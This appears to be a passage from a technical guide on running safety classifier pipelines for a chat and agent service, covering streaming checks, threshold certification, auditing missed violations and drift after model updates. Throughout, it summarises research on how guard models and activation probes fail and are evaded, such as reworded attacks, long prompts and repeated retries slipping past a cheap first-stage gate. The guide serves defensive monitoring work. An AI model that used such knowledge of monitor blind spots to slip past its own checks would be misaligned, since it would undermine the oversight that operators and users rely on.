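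A check on the user's message alone can stop a request before the model uses any compute on an answer. It can also run while the model prepares its first words, so the user may notice no delay. But it misses any harm that appears only in the response, such as dangerous detail in reply to an innocent-looking question.

Agents need more care because they act before they answer, so a check on the final output cannot stop an email that the agent has already sent. Pal and colleagues hold each request until the first check has passed, but their system does not inspect the agent's intermediate actions. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* lists separate checks for the user's message, the agent's calls to tools, the tools' replies and the final output. If a customer applies a check for violent content only to the user's message and the final output, the tool calls run without that check.

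Checking the complete response gives the classifier the most context, but the company then has to choose between holding the text back and showing it as the model writes. Holding back a 500-token response generated at 50 tokens a second would keep the user waiting for ten seconds. *PGuard* points out that if the text appears immediately, the user may have read all of it before the verdict arrives. A late check can still end the conversation or prompt a review of the account.

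Most chat services therefore need a check during streaming, while the model is still writing. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that updates its score after every token. It scores one token while the deployed model writes the next, so it adds delay only when its step takes longer than the model's. On one Nvidia H100 chip, a step took 22.2 milliseconds for one response and 23.7 for 64 responses at once. The chip can keep up with 64 conversations at once as long as each produces no more than about 42 tokens a second. If the model were faster, the text would appear only as fast as the classifier could score it, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains.

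Even if a classifier keeps pace with generation, it can't block text the user has read before the score crosses the threshold. Smoothing the scores reduces false alarms but delays the crossing by some tokens.

A service can close part of this gap by holding back each sentence until a classifier has checked it. For a sentence of 25 tokens, this delays the first words by about half a second plus the time for the check. *SentGuard* (2026) works this way, partly because single tokens give a classifier too little meaning to judge. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences. Its false alarm rate was 7.41%, about 25 times the example service's limit on wrongful blocks across all its policies, so at that setting it could serve only as a gate.

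Cloud providers offer their customers the same choice. By default, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both hold each chunk of text until the filter has checked it (for AWS, see *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). Both also offer an asynchronous mode. In Microsoft's version, text appears immediately and the warning follows within about 1,000 characters of the violation.

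A thousand characters is about 170 words, and how much harm that much text can do depends on the policy. One line can expose someone's home address, so text checked under a privacy policy needs to be held back until the check is complete. A fraudulent sales letter is much less useful if the stream stops after the second paragraph, so the company could reasonably accept the asynchronous mode for a fraud policy. For severe policies, holding the text back is justified even when the harmful instructions are long, because an attacker can ask for the missing part in the next message.

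## Choosing thresholds and demonstrating the error rates

With a shared gate, the company has to set thirteen thresholds for the example service, one for the gate and one for each of the twelve compute-intensive classifiers. These choices interact because the gate determines which exchanges reach the classifiers, and all twelve classifiers share one allowance for wrongful blocks. The company also has to show that the finished pipeline stays within its limits, which takes many labelled examples when violations are rare.

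### From labelled examples to a short list of settings

The company first divides its labelled examples into three parts, one for choosing settings, one for certifying them and one for a final test. None should overlap with the classifiers' training data. Related examples should go in the same part, because ten rewordings of one attack are hardly more informative than one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of monitors that read a model's activations, found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a public dataset on refusals also appeared in its training set. Removing them lowered one monitor's detection rate only from 71.9% to 70.7%, but the effect could be much larger in a more repetitive dataset.

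Next, the company runs every classifier once on every example and stores the scores. This includes examples that the gate would clear, since the gate might escalate them at a different threshold. The company can then try any combination of thresholds without running a model again. Scoring 100,000 exchanges with all twelve expensive classifiers uses 1.2 million units, slightly more than the live service is allowed to use in a day.

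The company first sets the gate's threshold to catch violations, because no later stage can catch one that the gate clears. It picks a threshold that escalates, say, 97% of known violations, then checks that the share of ordinary traffic escalated fits the compute limit. It then uses harmless exchanges to set the twelve final thresholds so that they limit wrongful blocks. If the gate escalates 6% of harmless exchanges, a final classifier can flag about 0.42% of those it receives and still block only 0.025% of all harmless exchanges.

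These thresholds are only a starting point, because a slightly looser or stricter gate might allow better final thresholds. Trying 20 values for each of the thirteen would mean about 80 quadrillion combinations. Fortunately, the problem splits into small pieces. A given gate threshold $g$ determines the compute, and the total wrongful-block rate is at most the sum of the rates for the twelve policies. The company can therefore choose each final threshold $t_k$ separately, to minimise

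$$w_k \, \pi_k \, m_k(g, t_k) + \lambda \, a_k(g, t_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the miss rate of the gate and classifier together, $a_k$ is the share of all harmless exchanges that they block, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on wrongful blocks that is the same for every policy. If the twelve values of $a_k$ add up to more than 0.3%, the company raises $\lambda$ and repeats the search. Each value of $\lambda$ takes 20 × 12 × 20, or 4,800, evaluations. The search may leave a little of the 0.3% allowance unused because there are so few threshold values to choose from.

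The result is one setting for each gate threshold. The company discards any setting that uses more compute and misses more violations than another. For example, among the single-policy cascades described earlier, escalating 20% of harmless exchanges uses more compute and catches fewer violations than escalating 5%, so the company would discard the 20% setting.

The company then certifies the remaining settings, picks one and runs the final test once. If a team sees the result, adjusts a threshold and tests again, it has used the test data for tuning, and the new result will probably look better than live performance. Gao's procedure guards against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the thresholds before the test and keeping failed runs in the results. One of Gao's test sets had 38 positive cases when the plan required 40, and Gao reported it as insufficient rather than adding more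 cases.

### What separate tuning wastes

Giving each stage its own target is simpler than a joint search, but it can leave much of the false-positive allowance unused. Suppose one team sets the first classifier in a single-policy cascade to catch 98% of violations, and another sets the second classifier to flag 0.025% of all harmless exchanges. Both teams meet their targets, but the cascade catches only about 88% of violations. If the classifiers err independently, it also blocks only 0.00125% of harmless exchanges, a twentieth of the allowance. Setting the second classifier's threshold with the first already in place would use the whole allowance and catch 96.5% of violations, as calculated earlier.

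In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in a three-stage pipeline. Keyword rules come first, then a small classifier that runs on a CPU, then a 130-million-parameter neural network that runs on a GPU. The small classifier escalates a prompt when its score falls within a fixed margin of the decision threshold. The table shows the effect of widening that margin from 0.05 to 0.15.

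| Task | F1, narrow margin | F1, wide margin | Delay, narrow margin | Delay, wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.911 | 0.912 | 32.3 ms | 33.1 ms |
| Jailbreaks with disguised spelling | 0.943 | 0.941 | 38.3 ms | 40.4 ms |
| Hate speech | 0.866 | 0.870 | 40.4 ms | 45.6 ms |
| Personal data | 0.990 | 0.990 | 2.9 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Toxicity | 0.773 | 0.797 | 58.6 ms | 74.5 ms |
| Jailbreaks from new sources | 0.478 | 0.573 | 39.4 ms | 42.9 ms |

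The wide margin was harmless for the first four tasks, but it added 16 milliseconds to the toxicity check. The researchers had set that classifier's threshold separately, at 0.15, the value that gave the best F1. A margin of 0.15 around it covers scores from 0 to 0.30. Most of the text scored in that range and so went to the slowest stage. A margin of 0.05 would cover only scores from 0.10 to 0.20. The company should therefore choose each policy's margin and threshold together.

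The rise in F1 on toxicity is harder to interpret. The neural network alone scored only 0.301, so sending it more text should hardly have helped. According to the paper, one of its toxicity results also uses a different version of F1.

On jailbreaks, putting the keyword rules in front of the small classifier cut the delay from 49 to 32 milliseconds but lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, probably because the rules blocked harmless prompts that the classifier would have allowed.

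### How many examples a claim needs

If a classifier misses a share $\varepsilon$ of violations, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent examples is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A test with no misses supports the claim "the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$" with 95% confidence if that chance is no more than 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The same formula works for false alarms. To have 95% confidence that its statements about twelve policies are all true, the company divides the 5% chance of error equally among them.

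| Claim | Examples needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| One policy's miss rate is at most 5% | 59 violations |
| One policy's miss rate is at most 1% | 299 violations |
| All twelve miss rates are at most 5% | 107 violations of each policy |
| One false alarm rate is at most 0.025% | 11,982 harmless exchanges |
| All twelve false alarm rates are at most 0.025% | 21,920 harmless exchanges |
| The pipeline wrongly blocks at most 0.3% | 998 harmless exchanges |

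The service's limit applies to the pipeline as a whole, so testing the total directly takes far less data than testing twelve tiny rates.

The 59-example test allows no misses, so a classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would pass it only 30% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses and still support the claim that the miss rate is below 5%. Under the exact binomial calculation (the Clopper–Pearson bound), it can allow one miss among 93 examples or nine among 311. The classifier with the 2% miss rate would pass the 311-example test about 90% of the time.

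The required sample grows quickly as the true rate approaches the claimed one. The example service's compute-intensive classifiers miss about 10.5% of violations when their thresholds are at 0.025%. The company would need nearly 500 violations of each policy to have a 90% chance of demonstrating a miss rate below 15%.

The false alarm rate is much easier to test, because harmless exchanges are plentiful and reviewers only have to read the blocked ones. If the pipeline blocks 0.25% of harmless exchanges, showing that the rate is below 0.3% requires a sample of about 95,000 harmless exchanges. In ordinary traffic, reviewers would have to read roughly 440 blocked exchanges, and nearly half of those would be real violations.

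In Gao's audit, a monitor of web agents had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, but a 10% limit on false alarms requires at least 29 and a 5% limit requires 59. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

The actual threshold needs testing even when a classifier's overall ranking score is good. On another set of agent tasks, one of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate it caught none of the 38 positive cases.

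### Certifying a setting with Learn-then-Test

The sample sizes above are for a single setting chosen in advance. If the company tries 20 settings on the same examples and keeps the best one, that setting may have been lucky. Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced, allows for the number of settings tried:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the certification data.
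2. For each candidate $j$, state the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit $\alpha$.
3. Count its errors $k_j$ on $n$ labelled examples and compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$:

$$p_j = P\left(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k_j\right)$$

4. Apply a procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\delta$, and certify the candidates whose null hypotheses it rejects.
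5. Use any certified candidate, such as the one that needs the least compute.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified setting meets the limit. The company can therefore look at the results before choosing among them.

Bonferroni's method works in step 4, but it becomes very strict when there are many candidates. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The company orders the candidates in advance, from most to least likely to meet the limit, then tests each one at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a candidate that does not meet the limit only if it certifies the first such candidate in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

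Suppose the company wants its gate to miss at most 5% of violations, has 500 labelled violations and sets $\delta$ at 5%. A looser gate catches more violations, so the company starts with the loosest. The error counts here are invented but fit the example gate.

| Traffic escalated | Compute | Misses among 500 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.06 | 11 | 0.1% | Certified |
| 7% | 0.94 | 12 | 0.3% | Certified |
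| 6% | 0.82 | 15 | 2.0% | Certified |
| 5% | 0.70 | 18 | 8.6% | Fails, so testing stops |
| 4% | 0.58 | – | – | Not tested |

The company can use the gate that escalates 6% of traffic, at 0.82 units. Bonferroni's method would require each of the five p-values to be at most 1%, and only the two loosest gates meet that requirement. Of those two, the 8% gate exceeds the compute limit, so the company would have to use the 7% gate, at 0.94 units. The order of the tests matters because if the company had started with the strictest gate, the first test would probably have failed and the company would have certified nothing.

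This certificate covers the average over all twelve policies. The 500 violations include only about 42 for each policy, too few to support a 5% limit on any one policy's miss rate, even with no misses.

Learn-then-Test can also certify a limit on misses and a limit on wrongful blocks together, using the larger of the two p-values for each setting. There is then no obvious order in which to test the settings, because loosening a threshold helps with one limit and hurts with the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from separate data, and Pona and colleagues did this when they certified the accuracy of their cascade.

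All these guarantees depend on future traffic following the same distribution as the certification data. Attackers have a strong incentive to change that distribution, and ordinary variation can change it too. Gao used 100 harmless agent cases to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7% (14 of 75). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate at least that high would have been below 0.2%.

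The pipeline that Majhi and colleagues built missed most jailbreaks from new sources. The small classifier confidently labelled 72% of them harmless, so they never reached the neural network, which caught 97.5% of the attacks when it ran on every input. More calibration data from the old sources would not have revealed the problem. A company that reports a miss rate should therefore state which attacks the rate covers and when it collected them.

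### A single calibrated threshold for streaming text

A classifier that scores text as the model writes it can raise an alarm at any point in the response. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor with one fixed threshold works about as well as methods designed for repeated testing, and is much simpler. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. They choose the threshold from labelled complete responses, counting a harmless response as one false alarm if its score crosses the threshold anywhere.

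They tried two versions. One limits the false alarm rate with high confidence, as in the sample-size table. The other uses conformal risk control, which limits the rate only on average over the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With $\hat R$ for the false alarm rate in a sample of $n$ harmless responses, it picks the most sensitive threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

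If the sample contains no false alarms, this takes 19 harmless responses instead of 59 for a 5% limit, and 3,999 instead of 11,982 for a 0.025% limit. But an unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds the limit.

The researchers compared both versions with two forms of a sequential test called e-valuator, which trains a separate estimator for each step and raises an alarm once the scores so far look much more like those of a bad response than a good one. They ran the comparison on wrong answers to mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to get harmful content, and a dataset with labels for harmful tokens. The simple thresholds stayed within their false alarm limits, while one form of e-valuator exceeded its limit at the two strictest settings with one model. E-valuator caught more bad responses than the simple thresholds in the harmful conversations,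 but fewer in the token-labelled dataset.

The simple thresholds also raised their alarms earlier on average, but the researchers averaged the delay only over the bad responses that each method caught. A method that also catches difficult cases, but catches them late, will therefore look slower. The strictest false alarm limit they mention is 5%, 200 times the 0.025% that the example service allots to one policy, and the comparison could differ at that lower rate.

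The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful responses in the token-labelled dataset when they used a classifier trained for it, but fewer than 80% in the harmful conversations when they used a general-purpose safety model. On mathematics, at a 30% false alarm rate, the generating model's own word probabilities, which need no extra model, caught about half the wrong answers, compared with over 90% for a separate checking model.

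Unlike e-valuator, the simple approach can limit misses instead of false alarms. The company picks the least sensitive threshold that keeps the miss rate on labelled violations under its limit, and accepts however many false alarms result. A new policy may have no labelled violations yet. *OSCS* proposes a way to limit the share of malicious inputs that a detector accepts. The method estimates how scores are distributed as traffic arrives, so it needs no known malicious examples.

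### Violations that nobody labels

Once a pipeline is live, reviewers mostly label the content it flags. If those are the only labels, the pipeline appears to catch every violation, because every recorded violation is one it flagged. A test set built from past flags has the same flaw, so a classifier that catches 59 out of 59 violations it had already flagged may still miss many others.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors perform a biopsy mainly on patients whose screening test was positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review found the bias, unnoticed by the researchers, in 26% of 145 studies, and a later review found it in 54% of 112 studies. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision, the share of flags that are correct, isn't biased in this way if the test result alone determines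 who gets checked. A company can therefore use its review queue to measure precision, but not its miss rate.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It needs labels for some of the unflagged cases, and it scales up each group to its full size. Let $N_+$ and $N_-$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ the shares of the labelled ones in each group that are violations. Then the estimated detection rate is

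$$\widehat{Se} = \frac{N_+ v_+}{N_+ v_+ + N_- v_-}$$

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. This gives 66.7 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan catches only an estimated 57%.

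The correction becomes unstable when reviewers find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the estimate would have been 77%, or 87% with one case. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which a person's chance of being checked rose with their test score, from 0.6% in the lowest tenth to 34% in the highest. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, which is about as precise as a study of 100 people who were all checked.

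The method also assumes that the choice of cases to check depends only on the recorded test results. User complaints break that assumption because people complain about exchanges that look harmful to them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to three prostate-cancer tests and recommends checking a random share of the people who test negative. Of the 403 men in its data, 221 were negative on all three tests, and only one of those had a biopsy, after separate software detected something on his scan. The estimate for more than half the participants therefore depends on one man who was not chosen at random.

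### Auditing the exchanges that pass

A random audit of live traffic would find very few misses. If the example service ran all twelve expensive classifiers at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 986,000 exchanges would pass each day, including 120 missed violations, or one in 8,200. Reviewers who labelled 1,000 passed exchanges a day at random would find a miss about every eight days, and a miss for any given policy about every three months.

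They can find more by sampling high-scoring exchanges more heavily. If the audit selects exchange $i$ with probability $q_i$, each miss it finds counts as $1/q_i$ misses, so the estimated total is

$$\hat M = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{misses found}} \frac{1}{q_i}$$

On the two-normal curve, 84% of the misses score higher on the relevant classifier than 99% of harmless exchanges do. About 101,000 passed exchanges a day score that high for at least one policy, and roughly one in 1,000 of them is a miss. If reviewers labelled 800 of these and 200 other passed exchanges each day, they would find about 24 misses a month instead of four. That is enough to estimate the number of high-scoring misses with a standard error of about 20%.

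The remaining 884,000 exchanges a day contain only about 19 misses, or one in 46,000. A month's 6,000 labels from this group would probably include none, but that result would be consistent with as many as 440 misses a day. The audit therefore couldn't rule out an overall miss rate of nearly 20%, although the true rate is 5%. If reviewers did find one, it would add about 4,400 misses to that day's estimate. For low-scoring violations, tests with known attacks are more informative than any affordable audit.

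In the shared-gate layout, the gate causes 72 of the 188 daily misses. Labelling escalated exchanges can reveal only the other 116. To look for the gate's misses, the company can run the expensive classifiers on a random 1% of the exchanges that the gate clears. This uses about 0.11 units per exchange, and the layout has 0.18 to spare. The classifiers would flag about 110 of the sampled exchanges a day, and roughly one in 165 of those would be a real violation. Each label would therefore be about fifty times as likely to find a violation as in the purely random audit.

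In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) save labels in the same way when certifying that a cascade makes few more errors than its slowest model would make alone. Only cases where the models disagree affect that difference, so the rest need no labels. But this comparison can't reveal violations that both the gate and the slower classifiers miss.

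## How the pipeline fails in service and how to notice

The error rates from a final test apply to the traffic, policies and models on the day of the test, and all three change. Most of the resulting failures produce no error message. If a gate begins to clear violations it used to catch, the service becomes slightly faster and cheaper to run, and users complain less. Counting blocks may not reveal the failure either. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that the number of blocks stays the same when new harm slips past a classifier.

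### Inputs unlike the training data

Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, only on short prompts. It missed 10% of plainly worded attacks in short prompts and 88% of attacks placed in very long ones. The tokens outside the attack probably diluted the signal, as they do in a probe that averages over the whole prompt. The probe raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, so a team that monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks.

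| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that scores ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe found by automated program search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
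| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The window probe and the automatically designed probe needed no long training examples. Training on long prompts gave the lowest miss rate of the four probes but cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in an accelerator's memory. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks. If that was the test's size, the window probe missed only about four more attacks than the probe trained on long prompts. For most companies, a better probe design is probably better value than training on long prompts. The result for Flash Lite shows that replacing the probe with a small language model would not have solved the problem.

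A probe trained to handle long inputs can still fail when the input changes in other ways. The probe trained on long inputs still missed 29% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Its training data had included only 41 such attacks.

The problem would barely change the gate's overall miss rate. If 1% of the example service's violations came in very long exchanges and the gate missed 88% of them, its overall miss rate would rise from 3% to 3.9%. Escalation rates by exchange length are a much better sign. Longer text tends to set off more false alarms, so a gate that escalates 6% of short exchanges and almost none of the long ones has probably stopped working on long ones. Escalation rates by language and number of turns can expose other failures. Until engineers repair the gate, the pipeline can send exchanges beyond the tested length straight to the compute-intensive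 classifiers, provided those have passed a test at that length.

### Savings that depend on familiar requests

Companies usually justify a cascade or router with a test showing that it saved compute with little loss of safety. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows how much such a result can depend on how the data is split. Its routers choose which language model answers a request, rather than which classifier checks it, but the problem is similar. The main dataset held 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Bhatti and Vaddina first split the requests at random into training and test sets, then repeated the experiment with whole categories kept out of training.

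With random splits, the router led to fewer harmful answers than the best single model, even when that model was chosen using the test results. On categories absent from training, the router did worse than a model chosen that way, and its median difference from a model chosen using only the training categories was zero. Its AUROC for predicting which requests would draw a harmful answer fell from 0.86 with random splits to 0.65 on the new categories.

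Choosing a single model in advance also became riskier when the test categories were new. With random splits, the model that looked safest in training gave harmful answers 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points more often than the model that was safest in the test. With new categories, this gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points, and it widened as the number of candidate models grew. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, the gap was smaller but grew seven- to ninefold when whole groups of tasks were new.

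The size of this effect is uncertain. Only three of seven safety datasets met the statistical criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had set, and the 11.3 points shrink to 1.2 if one of the two AI judges alone decides which answers are harmful. Cascades also saved less than they appeared to. Of 96 cascades, 16 beat fairly chosen alternatives with the same planned budget, but by less than half a point of harm, and six of those 16 cost more in actual use. Most of the worthwhile savings came from using a cheap model, and escalation added little.

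The example service's gate faces the same risk. Keeping rewordings of one scam in the same part of the data, as recommended earlier, only partly guards against it. Leaving each type of fraud out of training in turn, then testing on that type, better shows how the gate will treat a scam that nobody has labelled yet. If the miss rate jumps, the company should use a looser gate than the ordinary test suggests and accept the extra compute.

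Harmless traffic can also use up the compute that the gate saves. A widely reported hack might bring thousands of innocent questions about hacking, and the gate would escalate many of them. The shared-gate layout reaches its compute limit at an escalation rate of 7.5%, or about 6.6% if the company also audits 1% of cleared exchanges. When this failure occurs, the escalation rate rises while the share of real violations among escalated exchanges falls. Adding capacity for a few days is better than making the gate escalate less, which would miss more violations while the subject is popular.

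### Users who adapt

Once the gate clears an exchange, nobody reviews it unless it is picked for an audit sample. This matters most with people who keep trying. The shared-gate layout misses 188 of 2,400 violations a day, or 7.8%. If someone tried twenty versions of a request and each had that chance of passing independently, at least one would get through about 80% of the time. Similar versions tend to get the same result, which lowers the figure, but people also learn from refusals, which raises it. A version that works may keep working until someone changes the pipeline. The average miss rate on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined user will succeed.

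Kang and colleagues tested deliberate evasion by altering the text of violations that five of the strongest guard models had all caught. WildGuard then missed 20% of them and Granite Guardian 5B missed 93%, although the two had similar scores on much of the unaltered text. A company that chose between them on ordinary test results could easily pick the one that is far more vulnerable to evasion.

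A cascade is probably easier to defeat than a single classifier, because an attacker only has to get past the weaker first stage. The main evidence against this comes from paid testing by Cunningham and colleagues, which found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate in a cascade of two language models as in a single classifier. But those rates are based on only five and two weaknesses, which is consistent with the cascade being anywhere from six times harder to defeat to ten times easier. The testers also needed less time per discovery against the cascade, and the bounty terms and questions changed between the tests. The company was testing its own system, and only on weapons questions.

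Adaptation is easier to see in an account's history than in totals for the service. For example, an account's flags may suddenly stop while it stays just as active. The pipeline can then bypass the gate and send every exchange from that account to the compute-heavy classifiers for a while. It shouldn't lower the account's blocking threshold, because a pharmacist with a record of false alarms would then get even more of them. Running improved classifiers on stored exchanges can also reveal violations that earlier versions missed, if the company's privacy rules allow it to keep the text.

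An unrelated second classifier can catch some attacks that fool the first. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) altered 49 harmful inputs until one classifier scored them as safe, and another classifier still flagged 37 of them. In a separate test with two classifiers from the same model family, an attacker with full access to both got 11 of 20 inputs to score below both thresholds.

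### Weak policies behind a good average

The 19 guard models that Kang and colleagues tested on rules drawn from Instagram's policies had an average F1 of 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. A newer version of a model may be worse at a particular policy. Meta's LlamaGuard improved from an average F1 of 0.29 in its first version to 0.61 in its fourth on the Instagram rules, but on rules from European data-protection law, LlamaGuard 2 caught 60% of violations and LlamaGuard 4 caught 3%.

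Some classifiers have learned to respond to the format of an attack instead of its subject. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about tests from early 2025, describes products that flagged any question written in a familiar attack format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories. The comparison is a little unfair to tools built only to spot attack formats, but a company that used one as its weapons classifier would have had no protection against a direct question.

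The total number of violations caught can hide the complete failure of one classifier. The shared-gate layout catches about 2,212 violations a day, and if its fraud classifier stopped working, that total would drop by only 8%, while the fraud count would fall from 184 to zero. A partial failure is harder to spot, because a low count can also mean that few people are attempting fraud. The company should therefore rerun its labelled tests for all twelve policies whenever it upgrades a classifier.

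### Reworded policies and replaced models

When a company changes a policy, a classifier may continue to enforce the old one. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause that forbids a model to agree to help with a harmful request, even if its response contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers trained only on harmful content caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of this clause than of the clauses they had learned. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with images, where existing guard models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed rule about it.

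Sandoval and Topcu's remedy leaves the classifier unchanged. One small probe reads the classifier's internal activations after a "safe" verdict and estimates the chance that the new policy would disagree, and a separate probe does the same after an "unsafe" verdict. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. On that dataset, this brought detection of the added clause within 1.8 points of the rest. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had passed, but the share of safe items blocked rose by up to 7 points, more than twenty times the example service's whole allowance. Sending doubtful "safe" verdicts to another classifier would be more practical than blocking them.

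Replacing the deployed model causes a different problem for probes, because the new model's activations differ from those the probe was trained on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while switching between published versions of open models. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version, false alarms rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. A later update, from one chat version to the next, instead cut detection from 74% to 37%. In both cases, AUROC fell by less than 0.006. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

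Suppose the example service used a probe as its gate, and model updates changed its escalation rate in the proportions that Shire and Kim measured for a 5% threshold. The base-to-chat update would raise escalation from 6% to about 31% and compute to 3.8 units, which someone would notice within minutes. The chat-to-chat update would cut escalation to under 1% and compute to about 0.18 units, which could easily be mistaken for an efficiency gain.

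The best check is to run a stored set of harmless exchanges through the new model and count how many score above the old threshold, which requires no new labels. In Shire and Kim's tests, this caught 94% of the cases where the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. It also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases. Using the same stored set to reset the threshold brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target, though the detection rate sometimes stayed slightly below its old level.

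The stored prompts must be harmless. When ten of the thousand prompts used for a reset were harmful and high-scoring, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. With the example service's much stricter 0.025% threshold, 25 bad exchanges in 100,000 would be enough to cause the same failure, and the same number of unlabelled exchanges already contains about 20 violations of each policy. The company also needs a stored set of known violations, because it can't use harmless examples to tell whether detection has dropped for one policy.

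Some model updates degrade probes far more often than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that storing a model's weights at lower precision lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, privacy probes suffered such a drop in 57% of tests and refusal probes in 8%, so one probe's result is a poor guide to the others. Duan repaired every affected probe in a targeted set of tests by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, but AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks inputs. When Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one left the false alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so the threshold still needs resetting after the repair.

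### What to monitor and when to recalibrate

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to detect change, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. Leong used it to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample. It detected 87% of drastic changes from mostly harmless to mostly harmful text, after about 40 exchanges on average with the shorter window. On varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the test on similar traffic.

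The test works well for detecting that a new model has shifted every score, but poorly for detecting a rise in violations. If violations of one policy rose tenfold in the example service, the gap would be at most 0.0018, but even a comparison of two full days, with a million scores each, requires a gap of about 0.0019 for significance at the 5% level. The same rise would add more than 1,600 flags a day to a policy that normally has a few hundred, so the company should also count the scores near and above each threshold.

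Estimates of classifier errors have a similar limit. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor detected all ten simulated campaigns, but typically only after the campaign made up 11.5% of traffic. In the example service, all violations together make up only 0.24% of traffic.

A missing score can also look like a normal one. Leong found that when reasoning models had too few tokens to finish, they returned nothing, and the software recorded a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to score half of the harmless inputs and 117 to score half of the harmful ones, which were also longer. A sudden excess of identical scores is a sign of this failure, and the remedy is to treat an empty answer as a failed check.

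The table gives suggested triggers for the shared-gate layout, with the audit of cleared exchanges running.

| What to watch | Normal level | Trigger | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate, in total and by length and language | 6% | Above 6.5% or below 4.5% for a day | Rescore the stored exchanges and reset the gate if their scores have moved |
| Score distribution and flags for each policy | Level in recent weeks | Flags double or halve, or stored harmless scores shift | Label a sample, then reset that policy's threshold |
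| Misses found by auditing cleared exchanges | About 20 a month, or 1.7 per policy | 31 in total, or 6 for one policy | Loosen the gate and retrain it on the misses |
| Successful appeals against blocks, by policy | Level in recent weeks | Twice the normal level for a week | Recheck that policy's false alarm rate |
| Average compute | 0.93 units | Above 1 or below 0.75 | Compare the gate's escalation rate with its tested rate |
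| Delay and missing verdicts | Level in the final test | Slowest 1% exceed the limit, or missing verdicts double | Find the slow classifier and retest after any change to its time or token limit |

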